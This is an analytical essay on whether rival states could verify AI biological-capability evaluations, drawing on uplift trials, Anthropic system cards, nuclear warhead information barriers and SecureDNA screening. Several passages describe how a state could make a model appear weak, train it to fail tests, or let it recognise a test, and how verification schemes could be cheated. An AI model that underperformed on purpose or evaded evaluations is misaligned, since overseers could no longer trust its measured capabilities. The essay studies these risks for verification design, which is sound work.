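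Two rival states would face the same pressures and have a further reason to use proxies. A state that had people produce a real pathogen to test a model would appear to its rival to be running a weapons programme. A harmless task avoids this, and both states can read it before they approve it, although seeing it in advance also lets the tested state prepare its model.

Anthropic commissioned one proxy test from the firm Frontier Design Group. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists came from outside the relevant speciality. Independent graders could not reliably tell these three teams' plans from those of the two specialist teams, and the best of the three beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists with the model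 largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

This result applies to weapons only if planning a defence needs the same judgement as planning an attack. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought that the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no team working without it to test that opinion.

Developers can also lose confidence in a proxy. One of Anthropic's automated tests checks whether a model can design DNA that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic now doubts that the scores are a good measure of whether the designs would work biologically, because the grading program may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not function. It plans to drop the test.

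### Trials with people

A controlled trial compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. It matters because a model may give excellent instructions that add little to what a search engine offers.

Some trials test only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with outside specialists (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned without the model, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. Another group had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. This design lets researchers measure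 how much the model helps people write a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one.

By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but it materially improved people's plans only in the radiological domain. The biology result would therefore have met a treaty threshold of "expert-level instruction", but not one that required improvement over what people could do with the internet. Both results also depend on experts being able to judge from a written plan whether it would work.

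The trial by Hong and colleagues went further by testing people in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use as a tool. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their materials from a long inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

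The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates amount to five people against four, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete the sequence. The other results are more favourable to the models, with numerically higher success rates in four of the five tasks for the group that had them. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the other, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks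 in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with those models and that amount of practice, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a 90% chance of detecting it would require roughly 440 people per group.

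In treaty terms, this was a test with a sensitivity of 0.36. Suppose that a "capable" model is one that doubles a novice's odds, that the rival starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model is capable, and that the trial gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After a negative result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.64}{0.2\times0.64+0.8\times0.95}=\frac{0.128}{0.888}\approx0.14.$$

The rival would have learned less from this trial than from the attested test in the earlier example, which left 0.053.

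The trial was easier than the real work, because the researchers simplified some of the tasks and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Novices who fail at the easier version would probably fail at the real work too. Success would have been weaker evidence, because the obstacles that the trial left out might still have stopped them.

### The gap between test scores and laboratory results

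Hong and colleagues chose the models in their trial for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Participants could use o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting, and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers tests ranging from knowledge questions to an uplift trial, after which the company could not rule out a level of help that called for stricter safeguards. If a treaty had required a halt once a model reached expert performance in troubleshooting, o3 would have triggered it, even though access to o3 and the other models in the trial did not measurably help novices finish the work.

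Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that written tests may leave out what is hard about laboratory work, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn such skills better by watching. The other explanation is that novices did not use the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

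Some of these obstacles may not apply to later models. A model that makes fewer errors, or software that checks its suggestions, could help with cloning even if users were no more skilled. People also get more practice with AI every year. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. If a treaty relied on such trials, the results would usually describe models that their developers had already replaced.

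### How developers reach a finding

Developers act without waiting for any single test to be conclusive. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

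Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic based the CB-2 judgement on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across all the evaluations, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. The weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 included a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

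The evidence behind the judgement on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. The model exceeded Anthropic's thresholds for concern on two long virology tasks and on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts who tried to plan an attack with it rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No formula combines these results, so somebody at Anthropic had to weigh them.

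Anthropic admits that it cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treats the model as if it did. This is a sensible way for a company to use mixed evidence, and it requires only some extra safeguards. It would be difficult to transfer to a treaty, because a state would have to give up its training run and would demand better proof.

The wording of a threshold can also decide the finding. Anthropic judged that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than previous models had. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which a rival state could quote as an admission of "serious help with a weapon". The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Unlike a company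 revising its own policy, a state would need its rival's consent to change the threshold.

If the states compare each new model only with its predecessor, a series of modest gains could eventually cross the line without any one seeming large enough to change the finding. Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. The states could avoid this risk by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference model.

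The comparisons between models can also be challenged. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asks why Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, needs stricter biological filters than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looks marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 has other weaknesses, such as a tendency to over-engineer. Which model scores higher in virology also depends on the version of the test. Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a rule to stop any model scoring above 0.57 would have stopped only Opus 5 under the older version and only Mythos 5 under the updated one.

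Attestation could still have made clear which version of Mythos 5.1 produced each score. The model's card states in one place that all the evaluations in that section used the final version. A few pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier version without safety training, because the ordinary model tended to refuse. Signed hashes would match each score to a version, but readers would still have to judge how much weight each score deserves.

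Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. Their reports can inform the company's judgement, but the company still makes it. Two states would need a panel to make that judgement, and a rule for when its members disagree.

### Is the best evidence the hardest to attest?

Biological tests seem to get harder to attest as they get closer to the real danger. An enclave can fully attest a test based on a question set. In a laboratory trial, it can prove which model answered the participants and preserve the conversations, but it cannot show that the participants were novices, that they tried hard, or that nobody in the control group used AI at home. Hong and colleagues learned only by asking that four members of their control group had occasionally used AI tools.

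A state that wanted a negative result could exploit these gaps without falsifying any records. It could recruit people with little motivation, train them poorly in how to use the model, or end the trial early.

The claim is too strong as a general rule, though, because some good evidence comes entirely from software. Anthropic uses an RNA design task from the company Dyno Therapeutics, which has tested 57 skilled people on it since 2018. Their results provide a human baseline, and an enclave could run and score such a task. Esvelt proposes a similar software test for secret threats. One AI model would question the tested model at length, and a second, trained by a biologist to detect a particular threat, would check the answers for it. Both could run in an enclave, so neither state would have to read the conversations. But the states would also need evidence that the second model detects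 the threat reliably, and only somebody who knows the threat could provide that evidence.

Evidence that is hard to attest can also be weak. Expert ratings depend on people, whom an enclave cannot check, and three chemists using the same model disagreed about whether it helped at all. The laboratory trial came closest to measuring the danger, but it was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Some ways of verifying a trial don't require cryptography. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial began, and assigned participants to groups using random numbers that a public NIST service published at times fixed in advance. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff assessing them could not tell which group each came from. A rival state could go further by sending observers, helping to choose the participants and measuring half of each sample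 itself. This would be expensive and intrusive, but it wouldn't require trusting a chip maker.

### An attested test as a first screen

A cheap attested test might still be useful if a high score led only to further testing. Anthropic already does something like this. It may skip demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance frontier capabilities, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Gupta and colleagues also insist on separating preliminary screening results from confirmed findings of risk.

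Such a screen must miss very few dangerous models, because a model that it clears gets no second test. If 20 out of 100 models are capable, the test from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, would clear 76 models, including four capable ones. If the states lowered the threshold until the test caught 98% of capable models but also flagged 60% of harmless ones, it would clear only about 32 models, about 99% of them harmless. This test would be far too strict as a trigger for halting training, but it is much easier for the tested state to accept as a screen, because a false alarm leads to a further test instead of a halt.

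The screen also needs a sound proxy and good elicitation. Esvelt's experiment suggests having someone who already knows the answer question the model. If the model fails even then, it is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know the answer. The examiners would still need to fine-tune the model, in case the state had trained it to fail.

Finally, the screen must still tell models apart. The Virology Capabilities Test would do little to separate frontier models if the threshold were the expert average of 22%, because the latest models score more than twice that. It could clear weaker models, which would save the states a lot of work, but every leading model would go on to the next stage.

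The states would then have to decide whether training can continue during a trial that takes at least eight weeks. If it continues, the result will apply to a model that the state has already improved. If it stops, every flag would halt training for several months, and the tested state would again have a strong reason to fight for a lenient screen.

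## Nuclear warhead verification behind information barriers

Rival states have tried before to agree on tests of something neither could show the other. Starting in the 1990s, the United States and Russia worked on ways to check parts of nuclear weapons without letting inspectors see the object or the readings. Their equipment worked in demonstrations, but it has not been used under any agreement.

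Earlier treaties avoided the problem of verifying warheads by having states dismantle missiles and bombers instead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed these delivery vehicles were a reliable proxy for a state's capacity to strike. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a way to tell real ones from fakes, because the owner (called the host) could hand over a fake and keep the real one. But measurements good enough to expose a fake could also reveal the warhead's design, which the rival might use to improve its own weapons or judge how well the host's would work.

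### What the Trilateral Initiative agreed to measure

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted a system under which the two states could place surplus plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring, including intact warhead components with secret designs. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, lists four levels of ambition that the parties considered:

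1. Accept only material that no longer contains any secrets.
2. Accept secret forms of material, without trying to establish that they are warheads or parts of warheads.
3. Verify that each item is a warhead, or a specified part of one, and identify the model.
4. Start monitoring early enough to confirm that the warheads came off their missiles.

The parties chose Level 2. Level 3 would have raised much greater security concerns, and the IAEA would have needed reference warheads that it knew to be genuine. Choosing Level 2 made agreement easier, but a pass would mean only that a sealed container held enough plutonium of the right kind. Two states negotiating about AI could likewise agree to verify a score on a named test and leave open whether the model can help with a weapon.

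Even the weaker claim required measurements of secret objects. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, says that every method the parties identified could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The parties therefore agreed on an attribute test, which checks whether an object passes agreed thresholds. The instruments sit behind an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, here a yes or no for each threshold. The parties chose three attributes: the object contains plutonium, the plutonium is weapons-grade, and its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. They counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of the plutonium in both countries' weapons.

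The parties also had to decide how much to check. Their working group planned sample sizes on the assumption that a state that broke out with about 1% of the monitored stock could cause a strategic change, although nobody formally adopted that figure. If 1% of the items in a very large store were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

By November 2001, the two states had nearly settled on a model agreement. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, writes that the new Bush and Putin administrations then halted the work. A separate plutonium deal had already diverted some political attention. In 2002 the parties closed the initiative and declared it a success. In its final report, the working group found no technical obstacle, but neither state signed an agreement with the IAEA to start inspections. The working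 group was assessing its own work, and the system it assessed did not try to identify warheads.

### The AVNG demonstration

A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built a complete measuring system, called AVNG, to a design that Russian, American and IAEA experts had begun under the initiative. Smith reports in *AVNG* that the United States paid for the system. Its demonstration took place in June 2009, almost seven years after the initiative ended.

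*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of tests on plutonium samples with known properties. A green light meant that a sample met the attribute.

| Sample | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Ratio below 0.1? | Mass above 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kg | 0.07 | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 kg | 0.25 | No | No |

The lights gave the correct result every time, including for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The system also shut down as designed when the operators opened a door or cut the power. A fourth sample had a mass of 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds. It would have been the hardest to judge, but the account of the three days records no run on it.

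The American observers were not allowed near the machine, so they sat in a conference room with a telephone and watched videos of each morning's tests in the afternoon. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the observers checked that the videos were genuine. Each day they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also phoned to ask the operators to wave at the camera, and once chose which sample the operators would measure next.

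These tricks made it hard to pass off an old recording, but they gave little evidence about what happened inside the machine. For that, the observers relied on years of joint design work and on AVNG's two modes. The open mode displayed all the data from harmless samples, and the secure mode showed only the lights. The computer that took the measurements received no signal about which mode was on, so it could not measure correctly in one and falsify results in the other. The samples were also Russian, and a Russian institute measured them. American experts confirmed that the data matched the certificates.

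The operators imitated a classified object by filling in a groove that marked the container as unclassified. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes an earlier demonstration in which US experts used an American attribute system to measure an actual classified plutonium item in front of a Russian delegation.

An attribute test shows only that an item is consistent with the declared class, as Luke (2010) notes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, and no engineering can remove this weakness. Once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating the test will miss, according to Glaser, Barak and Goldston in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. With AVNG's 2 kg threshold, a host could remove 1.4 kg of plutonium from a 3.5 kg component and still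 get three green lights. An AI developer that knows the tasks in a test has the same advantage.

### Certification and authentication

The host certifies the equipment to make sure that no secret can leak, and the inspector authenticates it to gain confidence that the reading is true. Shea wrote in 2001 that every instrument would have to be made in, and certified by, the country that used it. This ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of authenticating equipment, and he called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

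The two processes conflict because each side wants to handle the machine last. If the inspector opens it after the host has certified it, the host can no longer be sure that it will not leak. If the host has it last, the inspector can't be sure that it will give true readings. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this:

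1. Both sides design the machine together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection, and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the first copy on known objects, then use it on the secret one.

The inspector never opens the machine that will measure the secret object, so the host's certification stays valid. The host does not know which copy the inspector will use, so it risks exposure if it rigs any of them. Suppose the host rigs two of five copies, and the inspector uses one copy and takes another home to examine. The host succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home an unrigged one, which has a probability of 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. If the inspector takes home all four remaining copies, rigging two always fails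 and rigging one succeeds 20% of the time. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can be cumbersome and expensive, because somebody has to guard every copy from the moment of selection.

Joint design helps both sides because each knows what the machine should contain and can refuse any part it doesn't understand, but it takes time. Luke writes that the experts on AVNG met twice a year in the early stages and spoke monthly, yet should have communicated more, and that the project lost time as staff left. He also thinks it helped that the problem was narrow. The two sides had settled on three attributes and assumed that all of them needed protection, so Russia did not have to explain to the Americans what was secret about each one.

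The calculation about rigged copies assumes that a laboratory can always find the tampering. Kowitt and colleagues doubt this for digital barriers, whose chips may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. An information barrier replaces the problem of trusting the warhead with that of trusting the barrier, which may be just as hard to solve.

### The UK–Norway exercises

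The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, studied the same problem together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states with nuclear weapons from helping states without them to make them, so even an accidental leak could breach the treaty. Hoibraten (2011) calls the project the first collaboration of its kind on verifying the dismantlement of warheads.

The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and the United Kingdom playing an inspector from a state without such weapons. The UK government describes the scenario as an agreement between two fictitious states, in which the host had promised to dismantle one notional class of warhead. In June 2009, British inspectors visited a mock dismantlement facility in Norway under managed access, a set of rules about where visitors may go and what they may see. According to the UK-Norway Initiative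 (2010), the exercise included the first field test of two information barrier prototypes that the countries had designed together. The work continued after 2010, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists research on managed access, information barriers and confidence in verification.

The exercises are evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can help design and operate such a barrier. They are weaker evidence about rivals, since the two countries are allies, the warhead was notional and neither side had a reason to cheat. The 2024 double-blind pilot took place under similarly easy conditions. Two states could still copy the role swap at little expense using harmless models, and each would see what the other needs before anything secret is at stake.

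### Matching a warhead without measuring it

A template test checks whether an object matches a reference warhead. It is harder to fool than a test based on a few thresholds, because a fake has to resemble the real warhead in every respect that the test can detect. But the comparison normally requires a detailed, highly secret measurement. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a protocol in *Nature* that makes the comparison without recording such a measurement.

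Their 2012 paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly fills ten pairs of buckets so that both buckets in a pair hold the same large, random number of marbles. Bob counts nine of the pairs to check that she has been honest. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

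For warheads, the host fires neutrons through the object at an array of bubble detectors, small tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Some parts of the object stop more neutrons than others, so the counts form an image. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out how to hide that image. The two sides agree on a target count $N_{\max}$. The host, who knows the count $N_{\mathrm{exp}}$ that the reference will add to each detector, secretly preloads the detector with $N_{\mathrm{pre}}$ bubbles so that

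$$N_{\mathrm{pre}}+N_{\mathrm{exp}}=N_{\max}.$$

For every pair of preloaded detectors, the inspector then chooses which one goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test.

Suppose the target is 5,000 bubbles and the reference adds 3,200 to one detector, so the host preloads 1,800. A matching object brings the total to about 5,000, which the inspector knew in advance. A fake that lets more neutrons through adds 3,600, bringing the total to 5,400. Counts like these vary at random with a standard deviation of about the square root of their average, $\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx71$, so the fake's count is 5.7 standard deviations too high. A matching object would almost never be that far off by chance.

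A dishonest host could preload 1,400 to suit the fake, which is why the inspector's choice matters.

| Preload | Object behind which the detector sits | Bubbles added | Total | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | Reference | 3,200 | 5,000 | None |
| 1,800 | Fake | 3,600 | 5,400 | 5.7 standard deviations above |
| 1,400 | Fake | 3,600 | 5,000 | None |
| 1,400 | Reference | 3,200 | 4,600 | 5.7 standard deviations below |

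A host that prepares one detector of each kind escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair each detector with the object the host intended. The chance of this is 50% in one round and about 3% over five rounds.

The host must also give the preload the same kind of randomness as the count from the object. If the host always preloaded exactly 1,800 bubbles, only the 3,200 from the object would vary, and repeated totals would have a standard deviation of 57 instead of 71. The inspector could then work out the secret number from that spread. Even with a random preload, the secret is safe only while the host is honest. An inspector who sees a total of 5,400 learns that the fake adds 400 more bubbles than the reference, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

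Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with real neutrons but no nuclear material. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under a hood and placed seven detectors behind them. One test object matched the reference and four had altered patterns. The method confirmed that the matching object was a match without revealing its layout, and could detect objects that differed significantly.

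The target in that experiment was 1,191 bubbles, reached by adding up ten runs. At that count, a difference of 8% of the target, as in the worked example, would be less than three standard deviations, so a single detector's result would be much less certain. The two sides would have to negotiate the target count, much as two states would have to negotiate the number of tasks in an AI test.

Philippe and colleagues also calculate a host's chance of cheating undetected when there are more objects. If one of ten objects is the genuine reference, the host's best strategy is to present nine identical fakes with nine matching preloads. The inspector's random assignment pairs them all correctly one time in ten. If each wrong pairing has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, the host evades detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 per round. They think this risk of detection may be enough to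 deter cheating, and further rounds would lower the host's overall chance of evading it.

The probe must also be sensitive to the right property. Neutrons at the energy used in this experiment reveal shapes well but interact similarly with some isotopes that are useful in weapons and some that are not. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, therefore add slower neutrons, which in their simulations distinguish a plutonium ball with 93.7% plutonium-239 from one with 81.2%. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, simulate another approach that uses neutrons at energies where particular isotopes absorb them strongly.

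Kowitt and colleagues have since built a barrier that uses that approach. It consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, large enough to X-ray or take apart, and uses no digital logic to handle the signal. It counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the count on a row of lights. Sensitive signals pass through only 15 of the parts. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness hides the object's own contribution, as the preload does in the bubble method. The counts from plates of highly enriched uranium agreed with each other and differed from those of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a part before delivery, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source.

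### The unverified reference

All these template methods prove that an object matches the reference, not that the reference is a real warhead. If a host supplied ten identical fakes and called one the reference, every detector would reach 5,000 and the protocol would correctly show that all ten were the same. The participants in the Trilateral Initiative had foreseen this problem when they rejected Level 3.

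The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a place where a fake would harm its owner. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors visit a random launch site unannounced and select a warhead from a missile on active duty. For a fake to have an even chance of being chosen, the host would have to put fakes on half its missiles and give up much of its deterrent. Inspectors could make cheating harder by choosing several warheads of the same type and comparing them. If 10% of the missiles carried fakes, three random picks would all be fakes about one time in a thousand, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would fail to match.

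This answer is good because it relies on the host's interests instead of its honesty, but it is incomplete because somebody must also guard the reference between the missile and the laboratory, and whenever inspectors use it later. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host prepare its preloads from other warheads of the same type, partly to avoid keeping track of the reference during that work. The 2017 paper on resonance fluorescence says that a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how a country's warheads change hands, and leaves the question open.

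Marleau (2015) raised a related doubt in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, presented at a meeting in Beijing. The host owns the preloads, the measurement and the result, so the inspector may wonder whether a relevant measurement took place. The concern is reasonable, because a successful test produces a flat image at the target count, and detectors without preloads would record the same image with no object in the beam. Marleau asks whether the inspector could supply an object that ought to fail. The Trilateral Initiative had planned a similar check for its attribute test, using plutonium samples that would pass or fail each threshold. The counterpart for AI tests would be a reference model.

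### Where the comparison with AI tests holds and where it fails

An enclave serves much the same purpose as an information barrier, so the tested state would have to certify it and the rival would have to authenticate it. Random selection could help here too. A state could buy a batch of chips and let its rival choose some for the test and others to take apart. This would expose tampering with individual chips, but not a flaw present in every chip that laboratory inspection cannot detect. Kowitt and colleagues addressed this problem with a circuit simple enough to inspect part by part, but a large AI model cannot run on a circuit of 500 components.

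Proving that two objects are identical is hard with warheads but easy with models, because anyone can compare the models' hashes. It is also less useful with models, because a tiny change to one weight gives a model a new hash but can leave its dangerous capability intact. By contrast, two warheads of the same design will behave alike, and a different design will usually look different to a good detector. To compare two models usefully, the states would have to compare the models' capabilities, which brings back all the difficulties of testing.

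The largest difference is that a warhead's physical properties are fixed. A component with 3.5 kg of plutonium has that mass whoever measures it, and a better instrument only makes the estimate more precise. An AI model's measured capability changes with elicitation, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, so a better harness may reveal a much higher capability instead of narrowing the uncertainty around the old estimate. AI examiners would also have to keep the tested model from recognising the test. Plutonium cannot detect a measurement, so AVNG's designers only had to keep its measuring computer from detecting whether outsiders could see the data.

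In warhead verification, the host wants to show that something is present, whereas a state that wants to avoid an AI trigger has to show that a capability is absent. A fake warhead that passes AVNG's test must contain over 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, which the host then gives up, but a state can make a model look weak with almost no effort. The closer nuclear comparison would be a test to prove that a container holds no plutonium. A host could try to cheat on that test by shielding the contents, so inspectors would have to look for shielding as well as plutonium.

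Neither kind of test covers what a state doesn't declare. Glaser and Goldston distinguish whether a declaration is correct, which their protocol addresses, from whether it is complete, and they call the possibility of hidden warheads very important. The Trilateral Initiative let each state decide what to submit. Making a hidden warhead requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a state has to produce in large facilities, whereas a state that has trained a powerful model can make a hidden copy by loading it onto other chips.

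## Secret hazard lists in DNA screening and chemical inspection

The warhead equipment never got past demonstrations, but two other kinds of inspection are in regular use even though they hide part of the evidence from the people who rely on them. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against a hazard list they cannot read, and chemical weapons inspectors can use instruments that report only the chemicals on an agreed list.

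### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

A customer orders DNA by sending a manufacturer the sequence as text. The manufacturer should refuse to make parts of dangerous viruses and toxins for people without permission. But the customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and somebody who knew exactly what the hazard list covered could try to design around it. SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in 2022, checks the sequence against the list without revealing either. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and a peer-reviewed version with the same title (2026) updates it.

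The system compares hashes of short fragments of DNA. Because such fragments are easy to guess, the hash needs a secret key that neither the manufacturer nor the database holds. Separate machines called keyservers apply it:

1. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping fragments and turns each fragment $s$ into a number $M(s)$.
2. It disguises this number by raising it to a random power $r$, and sends the result to the keyservers.
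3. The keyservers raise what they receive to the secret power $k$ and send it back.
4. The software undoes $r$, which leaves $M(s)^k$.
5. The database holds the same kind of number for every entry on the hazard list, and reports whether there is a match.

In symbols,

$$\left(\left(M(s)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r}=M(s)^{k}.$$

A toy example keeps only remainders after division by 23. Suppose the fragment's number is 3, the random power is 5 and the key is 4. The software sends the remainder of $3^5$, which is 13. The keyservers return the remainder of $13^4$, which is 18. Raising 18 to the power of 9 undoes the power of 5 and leaves 12, the same remainder as $3^4$ leaves. The keyservers received only the 13, which a different fragment with a different random power could also have produced. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can search through them.

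Anyone with the whole key could work out both the orders and the list, so the system splits the key into shares. The production system has five keyservers and needs any three of them. The shares work like points on a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so someone with only two shares can't rule out any possible key. The system also replaces the key every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change.

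If nothing matches, screening reveals the order's length to the database, and possibly whether the order shares fragments with other orders. A match reveals which entries matched but not their contents.

### Who holds the keys

Splitting the key protects it better from hackers than from the organisation that runs the system. In 2024, SecureDNA itself operated the keyservers and the database. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes the SecureDNA Foundation as the single root of trust, which generates the key, issues the root certificates and releases the software. Baum and colleagues had planned for the servers to generate the key jointly, so that it would never exist on any one machine.

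Two rival states would want to run the servers themselves. If each ran two and a neutral body ran the fifth, neither state could read the list or stop the service alone, but either could read it with the neutral body's help.

Sherman and colleagues studied the published code without attacking the cryptography. They found that the servers could not verify who was contacting them, so a corrupted server could have posed as a manufacturer and used its allowance of queries to learn parts of the list. They considered the risk low, and a change of about five lines fixed the flaw in the next version. The designers' mathematical proofs of security covered the abstract calculation but not this part of the software. SecureDNA's team told them that the main defence against such querying is monitoring, using software the team has not published.

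The design assumes that the manufacturer wants to avoid making hazards. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot stop the owner of an unlocked machine from using it to make hazards. For small machines that laboratories own, they suggest hardware that will not start until it receives a valid screening result. An AI treaty cannot assume the tested state's goodwill, so it would need similar hardware for every important training run.

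### Who writes the list

The 2024 paper says that "by design, no one" knows the readable list of hazards, but according to its appendices, SecureDNA's staff watched the news and scientific literature for new threats, chose the entries and removed those that were no longer credible. Every entry at the time was a public hazard. A way to add a secret hazard, known only to the scientist who reported it and one approved curator, was still only planned. The 2026 version claims only that no single party needs to know the list.

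By default, the list starts with sequences that governments control, and adds viruses that the scientific literature describes as potential causes of pandemics. Call this set $C$. The curators add a set $V$ of altered versions that they predict would still work, and then remove everything that also occurs in a set $A$ of harmless sequences:

$$\text{hazard list}=(C\cup V)\setminus A.$$

A curator can make a mistake in any of the three sets. If $A$ contains a mislabelled sequence, the system deletes a real hazard from the list and then screens correctly against what remains. In 2024, SecureDNA published all its code except the part that generates the database, so outsiders could check how the system compares an order with the list, but not how SecureDNA chooses what goes on it.

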